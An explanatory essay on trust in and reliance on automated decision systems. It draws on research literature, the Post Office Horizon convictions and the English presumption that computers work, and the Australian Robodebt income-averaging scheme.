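# Trusting automated decisions and being able to rely on them

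## What trust, reliance and reliability mean

Research on trust in automation examines why people accept or reject the output of machines, and when they have good reason to do either. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces this research to the 1980s, when computer-based decision aids spread and early studies found people following advice that was plainly wrong or irrelevant. The same questions now apply to software that helps decide who gets a benefit, a visa or a flat. Delegation means giving a system all or part of a decision that a person or office used to make.

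A clerk in a housing office uses a program that reads an application and returns the answer "not eligible", and she presses Accept. Trust is her attitude that the program will serve her well, reliance is her pressing Accept, and reliability is how often the program is right about the applications that reach that office. She may accept the answer without trusting the program because forty files have to go out by five o'clock, or trust the program but overrule it on a manager's order, and its error rate is the same either way.

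Now suppose the program always correctly adds up the income of everybody living at the address, but the housing rules count only the applicant's own income. The program is dependable but lacks validity, because it doesn't compute the quantity the decision needs. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a study of deployed systems that did not work, gives predictive policing as an example. The task needs accurate data on when and where crimes happen, but police records include only the crimes that victims reported or that officers went looking for.

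Reliability also depends on the conditions in which people use a system, so a figure measured in one place may not hold in another. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its Chinese-to-English translation had matched human accuracy. Raji and colleagues recount that outside researchers looked at whole documents and at the work of expert translators, and found that it had not. That year the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition product, at its default setting, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon answered that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But it had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it had not known that the default needed changing, so what mattered for that client was how reliable the product was at the default. Researchers therefore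 put weight on external validation, which means testing a system on people or places other than those it was built on, preferably by someone other than its maker.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as conduct

The usual definition of trust in automation comes from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*. They defined it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Some psychologists had treated trust as an expectation. The most widely used definition at the time made it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and others made it the state of being at risk. Lee and See organised these definitions using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed trust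 as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

The difference between trust and reliance matters when measuring either. A researcher who measures trust by counting button presses will also pick up the effects of workload, the operator's confidence in her own skill and the effort of switching the machine on. An operator can trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. The definition of trust includes vulnerability because trust only arises when something a person cares about depends on the machine. In an office, though, someone other than the person trusting the machine often has the most to lose, as when a housing clerk risks a reprimand but the applicant could lose the flat.

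In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways that reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for when designers automate a function, or managers install the automation, without due regard for the effect on the people who work alongside it. The term is useful in the clerk's case because somebody decided to put forty files on her desk, and blaming her for pressing Accept would overlook that decision.

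Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and overlook evidence against it. Experiments can measure it, and the term should not be used for every bad outcome that involved a computer.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

With advice that is either right or wrong, and a person who either accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
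|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance (a correct refusal) |

Appropriate reliance means following a system's output when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. This is hard to observe. Suppose the housing program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 right. One clerk accepts all 100 answers. Her colleague rejects ten, including all five wrong answers and five right ones. Since rejecting a "no" means deciding "yes", both clerks end with 95 correct decisions. The first clerk over-relied on the program in five cases and did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The second caught all five of the program's errors but added five of her own. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see no difference between the clerks, and one who looked at agreement with the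 program would prefer the first.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same criticism of research practice, that trust questionnaires do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person may trust a system because it happens to agree with them, or distrust it but have to use it. Of the 729 results their search returned, only 22 papers met their criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Twenty of the 22 used novices as subjects. Far more research examines whether people trust AI than whether they follow it at the right moments, and it would be a mistake to treat findings about trust as evidence about appropriate reliance.

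### Whether software can be trusted at all

Engineers may define trust in whatever way helps them, but some philosophers object that the word then covers too much. They distinguish trust from reliance, a distinction that goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*. For Baier, to trust people is to rely on their good will towards you. You can rely on their habits, fears or greed without trusting them. Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. After a poisoning scare, people may still buy food at the only shop in town because they count on the new security guards, so they still rely where they no longer trust. Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". It differs from mere reliance in that the other person can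 betray you.

Baier adds that we trust someone *with* something and usually leave them discretion in looking after it, which bears directly on delegation. This discretion has limits that normal people pick up from cues. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple exceeds them and so acts in an untrustworthy way, even if she means it kindly.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses this line of thought to criticise the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had proposed that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. He argues that for one party, A, to trust another, B, A must have confidence in B, believe B is competent, and be vulnerable to what B does. AI can meet these conditions. But A must also be open to betrayal by B, and must think that B acts from good will or from a commitment to A. AI fails these conditions because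 it has no feelings to be moved by and cannot answer for what it does. A "rational" account of trust drops the last two conditions and treats trust as a calculated prediction, but Ryan argues that this only describes reliance. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats women on his staff well because he fears a lawsuit. They can predict his conduct and rely on it, but it would be odd to say they trust him. Ryan also worries that if people call AI trustworthy, its makers and users may avoid their responsibility for it.

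Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* that trustworthiness does not require good will. They hold that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations, and that things with functions have something close enough to obligations, as a heart ought to pump blood and a diagnostic program ought to detect disease. They borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If a colleague brings spare sandwiches every day, you have reason to predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't, because he never owed you any. If trust differs from reliance because it involves being entitled to something and not just predicting it, then software with a function can be trusted as well as relied on. Their view fits ordinary speech, since people say they trust their own car and distrust the neighbour's wreck. People who do not trust a good diagnostic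 system may also refuse to rely on it, and be harmed as a result.

A video recommender built to keep people watching may do so very well by feeding them conspiracy theories. Two commentators, Carter and Nyrup, object that such a recommender seems to count as highly trustworthy on Kelp and Simion's account. Kelp and Simion accept part of this. They reply that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. Their answer is consistent, but it means that a user learns nothing from the word "trustworthy" until she knows what the function is and whether she shares that goal, which is the question of validity again.

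Others have looked for a compromise. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) keeps the word "trust" because people do attribute intent to AI, and calls such trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness caused it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also uses the broad sense, but concedes that calling AI trustworthy risks making it sound human. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes starting from reliance and treating trust as a property of it, so that, roughly, the less you need to monitor a system while still relying on it appropriately, the more you trust it.

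Ryan seems right about responsibility but less convincing about the word "trust". Lee and See's definition doesn't require a machine to have good will, so one can use it without supposing that software cares about anybody. But when the program wrongly refuses an applicant, the housing office and the company that sold the program owe her an answer, and no account of machine trustworthiness should change that. Whichever view of the word is right, someone still has to find out how often the program is wrong.

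### The argument that delegation runs ahead of reliability

Raji and colleagues begin their paper with the sentence "Deployed AI systems often do not work." From the evidence they collect one can build a general argument:

1. Institutions take up a decision system when it is on sale, looks cheap and comes with a claim that it works.
2. Only tests on the kind of cases, and in the kind of setting, where an institution will use the system can show that it works there.
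3. Institutions often adopt systems before anyone has run such tests.
4. An untested system may fail often, and in ways its users do not notice.
5. The people about whom the system decides bear the cost of its failures, and most of them can neither inspect it nor get a mistake undone quickly.
6. So institutions often delegate decisions before they have grounds to rely on the system, at the expense of people who had no say in it.

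The paper quotes an estimate that nine in ten American landlords received automated tenant-screening reports, which the source of the estimate called cheap, fast and "not necessarily accurate". New York's transit authority went ahead with a face-recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. During the pandemic, developers rushed out AI tools for COVID-19 whose usefulness went untested for some time, and later studies found them unfit for clinical use. The people harmed by such errors include more than 20,000 in Michigan whom an algorithm called MIDAS falsely flagged for unemployment-benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state cleared him two years later.

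Idaho's Medicaid formula shows how the premises fit together. In 2011 the state began work on a formula to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When recipients reported sudden deep cuts, the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union tried to find out how the state had calculated the allowances, and learned only that the method was a trade secret. Court-ordered disclosure later showed that the builders had discarded two-thirds of their historical records because of data-entry errors and data that made no sense. Idaho formally had human oversight, which means that a person can monitor, correct or overrule a system, but the people who reviewed appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

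Raji and colleagues think the pattern persists because even critics assume the products work. Guidelines on AI ethics focus on the misuse of working systems. Audits of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from protected groups but rarely test whether it can pick good employees.

The authors selected 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the harm, using a database of more than 800 incidents compiled by journalism professionals. These cases are good evidence that systems fail in many different ways, from impossible tasks to false advertising. They cannot be used to calculate how often systems fail, because the list leaves out every system that worked. The premise that untested systems may fail still holds, but concluding that most of them do fail requires other evidence.

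### The argument that waiting has victims

The opposing case starts from the fact that the application on the clerk's desk will get an answer one way or another.

1. If the system does not decide, a person will, and people err too.
2. An office that has never measured its own staff's errors has no better grounds for relying on them than on the program.
3. Where the system errs less than the person, every month of delay brings wrong decisions that the system would have avoided.
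4. Some evidence can come only from use, since no trial reproduces every condition an office will meet.
5. So a rule that demands proof from the system alone will sometimes keep the worse decision-maker in place and harm people whom the better one would have spared.

This argument has support beyond the people who sell such systems. A long record of research comparing statistical prediction with human judgement, in pretrial release and other fields, gives no reason to assume that humans do better. Kelp and Simion argue that AI already diagnoses certain cancers much better than human doctors, so distrust stands in the way of people's wellbeing. Harm from automated decisions is also more likely to be recorded than harm from human ones. Brian Russell's case has a court file, but no database of AI incidents includes the patient whose tumour a doctor missed while a hospital committee was still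 considering software that would have found it, or the applicant whom a tired clerk refused by hand.

The argument against waiting depends on its third step, which begins "where the system errs less". In medical imaging, the evidence that systems do err less was thin for a long time. Raji and colleagues cite a review of studies that compared image-reading algorithms with clinicians. Among 81 non-randomised studies, the median number of human experts was four, and more than 90% did not give full access to their data and code. The case against waiting therefore depends on the same measurements as the case for waiting, though its supporters can fairly object that people's error rates should be measured as well as the machine's. People still disagree about what to do while nobody knows those rates, and a little arithmetic helps with that question.

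### What a wrong decision costs

Let a wrong decision cost 100, in whatever unit. The person errs in 8% of cases and the system in 5%. The office can also have someone check each of the system's answers, which costs 3 per case and catches a share *d* of its errors. The expected costs per decision are:

- the person alone: 0.08 × 100 = 8
- the system alone: 0.05 × 100 = 5
- the system with a check: 5(1 − *d*) + 3 = 8 − 5*d*

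The system alone does better than the person. Adding a checker lowers the cost only if 8 − 5*d* is less than 5, so *d*, the share of errors she catches, must exceed 0.6. If she catches half the errors, the cost rises from 5 to 5.5, because her time costs more than the mistakes she prevents.

This calculation still overstates the value of the check, since it assumes she never overturns a correct answer. Suppose she wrongly rejects 1% of the system's correct answers. With 95 correct answers in every 100, that adds 0.95 to the cost, and she must now catch more than 79% of the errors for the check to be worthwhile. If she rejects more than about 2.1% of the correct answers, the check loses money even when she catches every error. Under-reliance is expensive when the system is mostly right, because there are many correct answers to reject.

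Good calibration can reduce the share of errors a checker must catch for checking to be worthwhile. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that claims made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. (Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities.) Suppose that a system has 80% confidence in 20 of every 100 answers and close to 99% in the rest. If it is well calibrated, four of its five errors will be among those 20. Checking only these costs 0.6 per decision instead of 3, and is worthwhile if the checker catches more than 15% of the errors in them. If the confidence figures are wrong, the errors may be among the 80 answers that nobody checks.

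The calculations so far assumed that the system's error rate was 5%. Suppose instead that the rate is known only to lie between 1% and 15%. The system's expected cost is then between 1 and 15, while the person's is 8. The office should choose the system if the error rate is below 8% and the person if it is above 8%, but nobody has the evidence to tell which is the case. Treating every value in the range as equally likely does not settle the choice, because the average is 8%, which makes the two expected costs equal. Under that assumption, a check would beat both options if it caught more than 37.5% of the errors, but someone would have to measure that share, *d*, as well.

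The same figures can be used to calculate the value of a test. If the office could learn the system's true error rate before deciding, half the time it would find a rate below 8%, averaging 4.5%, and adopt the system. The other half it would keep the person, at 8%. The average error rate would fall to 6.25%, a reduction of 1.75 percentage points. Keeping the person until the result arrives adds no errors on average, because the two options have the same expected error rate. In this case, the critics of hasty delegation are right. But if the plausible range is only 1% to 9%, the system's expected error rate is 5%. Leaving decisions with the person then adds 3 percentage points to the expected error rate, while knowing the system's true rate would reduce it by only about 0.06 points. Here the people who complain about waiting are right. Which side is right depends on how much of the plausible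 range lies above the person's own error rate, which also has to be measured.

In 2015 the Educational Testing Service, an American company that ran English tests for British visas, used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to sit the exam. Raji and colleagues, citing the National Audit Office, report that it classified 58% of 58,459 UK tests as "invalid" and a further 39% as "questionable". The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate the results, did not at that stage get an expert opinion on the voice evidence, and began to cancel visas. Experts for the Home Office and for the National Union of Students later disagreed about the method's error rate, with estimates ranging from 1% to 30%. If those rates are read as the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, between about 340 and about 10,000 tests were wrongly classified as invalid. About 12,500 people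 appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, but only a fraction of those won by disproving the charge of cheating.

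## The Post Office Horizon system and the presumption that computers work

Like the people whose English tests the voice software had rejected, British subpostmasters had to clear their names, but in the criminal courts rather than in immigration appeals. A rule of evidence there required judges to presume that a computer had worked correctly.

Subpostmasters run Post Office branches under contract, often inside a village shop. From 1999 the Post Office, a state-owned company, gave them Horizon, an accounting and stocktaking system from Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each sale, deposit and pension payment and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. At the end of a trading period the subpostmaster counted the cash and entered the total. If the total was less than the amount Horizon had calculated, the screen showed a shortfall.

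Suppose a branch starts the day with £5,000, takes in £8,000 and pays out £6,000, so it should hold £7,000. If Horizon records one £1,000 deposit twice, it will show a balance of £8,000, and a subpostmaster who correctly counts £7,000 will appear to be £1,000 short even though no money is missing. Recounting the cash won't reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in Horizon's record.

The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. The Post Office treated a shortfall on the screen as such a loss and told them to pay it. They also had to declare their accounts before they could start the next trading period, so some who could not pay declared cash they did not have. That exposed them to a charge of false accounting, even if a Horizon error had caused the shortfall. According to Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer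 evidence*, the Post Office secured a conviction for false accounting against Jo Hamilton, who later helped to expose the scandal. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

Even when Horizon worked properly, it computed only the difference between two totals. Theft, a mistyped amount, a dishonest assistant and a software fault can all produce the same difference. The figure therefore lacked validity as well as reliability as proof of theft.

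### How two of the bugs worked

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court of Justice's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts on numerous occasions. An appendix, the High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the bugs and the years in which they occurred.

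The Callendar Square bug is named after a branch in Falkirk. It affected the first version of Horizon, in which each counter in a branch kept its own copy of the records and sent new entries to the others. A fault in the underlying software sometimes stopped a counter from receiving them. Suppose a subpostmaster moved £1,000 from one till to another and accepted the transfer. A counter that had not received the record of the acceptance would still show the transfer as waiting. If somebody accepted it again there, Horizon recorded £1,000 leaving the first till and £2,000 arriving at the second. Its records then showed £1,000 more than the branch had, so it reported a shortfall.

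The receipts and payments mismatch bug appeared in Horizon Online, the version that followed, and most of the incidents on the court's list occurred between August and October 2010. When a subpostmaster closed a trading period with a discrepancy, Horizon gave her the option of moving it to a holding account. If she cancelled and carried on in the same session, the discrepancy vanished from her screen but stayed in the Post Office's central records. She believed that her branch had balanced, while the Post Office's books could show a loss. The bug did not create discrepancies, but by hiding them it prevented subpostmasters from looking for the cause while the transactions were fresh.

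Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss the mismatch bug in 2010 and counted about 40 affected branches. They also noted that publicity might damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which branches disputed its data. That October a jury convicted Seema Misra of theft. She was a subpostmistress in Surrey who had blamed Horizon for her losses. The Post Office's lawyers had received a report on the bug days before her trial but did not disclose it to her. She went to prison while pregnant, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

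### From section 69 to the presumption

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 governed computer evidence (quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). To use a computer-produced document to prove a fact, a party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document.

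In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacement. It thought most computer errors were either easy to spot or caused by mistakes in the data people typed in. The two bugs above fit neither category. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in the Solicitors Journal, reports that the Post Office supported the repeal and argues that the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong from the start. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly.

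Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* describes the rule as a presumption about "mechanical instruments" that courts seem to have extended to computer networks. The extension is doubtful because a stopped clock is usually easy to notice, whereas software can handle millions of transactions correctly and fail only when somebody presses Cancel at one particular step.

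The presumption is rebuttable. When the prosecution produces Horizon's figures, the court assumes that the computer was working correctly. If the defence can show that the software may not have been functioning correctly, the prosecution must then prove that it was. Defendants did not have to prove that Horizon was faulty, but they needed some evidence that it might be, and Fujitsu held the best evidence. Its engineers kept a Known Error Log describing faults and ways around them, as well as records of the problems that branches had reported.

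A subpostmaster had seen none of this. She could testify that she had not taken the money and could not explain the shortfall, but a thief would say the same. If her lawyers asked for the logs, the prosecution could reply that she had not identified any fault they might be relevant to, but she needed the logs to identify one. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* likewise objects that a defendant is unlikely to obtain the necessary evidence without access to the computer system.

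Criminal procedure guards against this by requiring prosecutors to disclose material that could undermine their case. In many of these cases, though, the Post Office was both the prosecutor and the supposed victim. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions an abuse of process.

### The scale of the convictions

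Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, reported for the Press Association in October 2026 that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. The Solicitors Journal puts the number of convictions at more than 700. Published totals differ partly because the Post Office was not the only prosecutor. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as a group, so people did not have to appeal one by one.

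The Act does not cover subpostmasters' convictions in cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which still stand unless a court overturns them. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. The Act also does not cover convictions connected with Capture, an earlier accounting program that some branches used between 1992 and 2000. The consultancy Kroll concluded in 2024 that Capture, too, was likely to have been faulty.

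Many more people lost money than went to court. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The department also announced an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

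In July 2025, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report, which covers the human effects of the scandal and compensation. Families had told the inquiry of at least 13 suicides that they attributed to Horizon. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could make errors, while the company still maintained that its data were accurate. The inquiry has not yet published its full findings on the conduct of the Post Office and Fujitsu.

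### The case for presuming that computers work

Almost every prosecution now involves a computer. The Ministry of Justice cites fraud and sexual offences, which involve a lot of digital material, and driving offences, which courts handle in large numbers. It adds that section 69, if Parliament brought it back, might cover everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages. Most such evidence is sound, and nobody gains from making a prosecutor call an engineer to prove that an ordinary phone can store a message. EMM Legal's *'Hard Cases Make Bad Laws'* suggests the outcome could be one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' obligations in a generation.

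The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* says that an average fraud case contains over 4 million documents. Investigators gather all of this material, but a prosecutor puts only a small part of it before a jury, and the defence disputes only part of that.

How a case comes to court also matters, because accusations start from accounts that show a shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit 12 sets of accounts a year, or 120,000 in all. In this invented example, the software creates a false shortfall in one set out of every 1,000, and theft creates a real one in one out of every 2,000. The software handles 99.9% of accounts correctly, but it still produces 120 false shortfalls a year, against 60 real ones. If those are the only causes, two-thirds of the shortfalls that reach an investigator are false. A presumption based on how computers perform in general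 would therefore be wrong about most of the accounts that end in an accusation, even though it would be right about nearly all accounts.

The Ministry of Justice also argues that the presumption did not cause the injustice. Its January 2025 press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and notes that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. This is correct but incomplete. Misra's lawyers needed the report on the mismatch bug whichever side had the burden of proof, but the presumption meant the Post Office could win without explaining how Horizon worked or how often it failed. The press release accepts that changing the rule could leave defendants better equipped and put more of the onus on the party that supplies the evidence.

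### Proposals for reform and the government's response

The ministry ran a call for evidence from 21 January to 15 April 2025. It asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and what should replace it. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and data extracted from mobile phones.

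The breathalyser seems to be on the wrong side of that line, because it calculates an alcohol level from a sensor's signal. Software that only stores evidence can fail too. The Solicitors Journal refers to a bug at HM Courts and Tribunals Service that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to seem lost. The bug came to light in August 2025.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, proposed a different way to classify computer evidence. It would use the term "software-generated digital evidence" for the direct output of a computer process, as distinct from a recording of something a person did. It also proposed a hierarchy that separates rule-based or regulated systems from semi-automated technologies and from complex systems that deal in probabilities. The group's summary of its reply calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because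 police now use software to identify suspects and predict risk. The proposal addresses a weakness in the old test of whether a computer was "operating properly". A face-recognition program may meet that test and still match the wrong person, because it produces some false matches even when it works as designed.

Other replies stayed closer to the existing law. Alistair Kelman and James Christie proposed a very short amendment which, according to *Recommendations to Government*, would pay for itself. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), Stephen Mason, a barrister who has argued against the presumption for more than a decade, described their submission as important.

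On 11 February 2026, before the ministry had acted, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords to reinstate section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the aim, and argues in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that AI and deepfakes make admissibility requirements more important.

Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters. In *R v Shephard* in 1993, the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that the section did not require an expert and that a store detective could vouch for a shop's computerised tills. In the Misra case the Post Office called a Fujitsu engineer anyway, and he defended Horizon. The section was also in force for nearly all the years in which branches used Capture, and people who used Capture were still convicted. How far those convictions depended on Capture's figures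 is disputed, but they suggest that the old law was not a sufficient safeguard.

Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment and returned on 10 March with another, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence on any of three grounds:

- nobody challenges it
- in the court's view, nobody could reasonably challenge it
- the court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable

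This deals with the objection about delay much better than section 69 does. The court can admit an undisputed text message on the first ground without a witness, and it spends time only on evidence that somebody contests. But a defendant still has to know enough to challenge the evidence. In the same debate, reported by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could do that without proper access to the system. The amendment left this to rules of court, which would have had to provide a reasonable opportunity for a challenge.

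The minister described the law abroad in a letter to Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters for nearly two decades. According to the letter, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process of authentication. Lord Arbuthnot remarked that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. The letter does not measure the burden of these rules, so it cannot show that the change would impose only a small one in England, but it does make it harder to claim that the courts could not cope.

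The government has not removed the presumption. Chakrabarti also withdrew her second amendment, after meetings with the minister that gave Arbuthnot the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He pointed out that this would leave the presumption in place. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, said that the need to remove the presumption was now clear and asked what had come of the call for evidence, as Parallel Parliament records. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes another minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying that work is under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion". In September 2026, seventeen months after the call closed, the ministry was still promising on its page a summary of the replies "in due course".

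The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has referred Capture convictions to the Court of Appeal, but the Post Office is opposing the appeals. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, argues that it is unclear how far the cases relied on Capture and that other evidence may support the verdicts. In *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, Flinders reports that the chair of the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board wrote in reply that the Post Office has a "blatant" conflict of interest.

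In the Horizon trials, the law required the court to assume that the software had worked unless there was evidence that it might not have. No law required the housing clerk with forty files on her desk to trust her program. Australia's welfare agency later also left people to disprove the debts its computer had calculated. The subpostmasters faced a particular difficulty because the Post Office, which relied on Horizon to prosecute them, and its supplier held the records of Horizon's faults. A court could address this by applying the presumption only once the party relying on the computer had handed over its error logs. A party that refused would have to prove that its computer worked.

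## Robodebt and the averaging of incomes

Robodebt was an automated scheme the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to claim back welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Welfare recipients had to disprove a figure that a computer had produced, as did the subpostmasters, whom English courts tried under a presumption that computers work. Unlike Horizon, which had bugs nobody intended, the Robodebt software carried out the calculation its designers had asked for, but the law did not allow that calculation.

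### How a year's pay became a debt

Australians on income support reported their fortnightly earnings to the Department of Human Services, and the law based each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's income. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office over a longer period, often the whole financial year. To compare the two, the department sent the tax office a file of everyone who had received a payment in a given year or owed the department money, along with their partners. The tax office matched these people with their employers' figures and returned the records, as IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* describes.

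Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. The overview of its final report, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces, sets out what happened next:

1. The system compared the employer's total with the income the person had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, did not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period.
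4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight from this averaged income and treated anything above the new figure as an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the money, sometimes with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, take a tax refund or send in debt collectors.

Some people confirmed the employer's total because it was what they had earned that year. Nobody had warned them that the system would then average it.

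Here is an invented example with simplified benefit rules. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. She claims it only when she has no work, and receives 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, all of it correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the system calculates:

- averaged income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
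- benefit at that income: A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50
- supposed overpayment: A$500 − A$50 = A$450 a fortnight
- false debt: A$450 × 13 = A$5,850

With the penalty she would owe A$6,435, nearly everything she had received.

Another woman who earned A$1,000 every fortnight would have the same A$26,000 on her tax record. If she hid her earnings and drew A$500 in each of 13 fortnights, she really would owe A$5,850. Nobody could tell the two women apart from the annual total, because it doesn't show when they earned the money.

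Under these rules, averaging gives the correct total for somebody who draws the benefit all year and earns between A$100 and A$1,100 every fortnight, because each extra dollar in that range reduces the benefit by 50 cents. It gives the wrong total when people move in and out of work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

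### Correct software and an invalid rule

A tester who checked this calculation against its specification would have found that 26,000 divided by 26 gave 1,000, and passed it. The software could be reliable at averaging and still lack validity, because the Social Security Act 1991 required the calculation to use actual fortnightly income.

Legal review or a comparison with payslips could have caught the problem with averaging incomes. An official could have taken a few hundred old cases, calculated each debt from the average and again from payslips, and counted how often the two agreed. The department probably had suitable records, because its officers had for years asked employers for detailed pay information when they could not otherwise explain a discrepancy. It also ran a pilot and a manual version of the scheme in 2015 but, according to the Royal Commission, launched the full online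 system in September 2016 without properly evaluating either.

The online system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Nobody had tested the screens with recipients. Better testing could have fixed these faults, but the woman in the example would still have received a bill for A$5,850.

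### Why the government wanted the scheme

Some recipients were overpaid because they declared their income incorrectly, and recovering that money is a reasonable aim. The department had identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, but its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, so reviewing them all would have taken more than 40 years. The government had promised to control the budget, and it expected the package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Recipients would get a chance to correct the figures before the department raised a debt.

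Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, calls income averaging a "longstanding practice" in his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), which defends his evidence about its history. The Royal Commission accepted that officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances, and often when the recipient agreed that the average matched what they had earned. Robodebt applied averaging automatically whenever someone failed to supply acceptable information.

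The expected savings were also doubtful. A discrepancy did not prove an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The Royal Commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the money, so the amounts recovered from them were a poor guide to what the remaining files would bring in.

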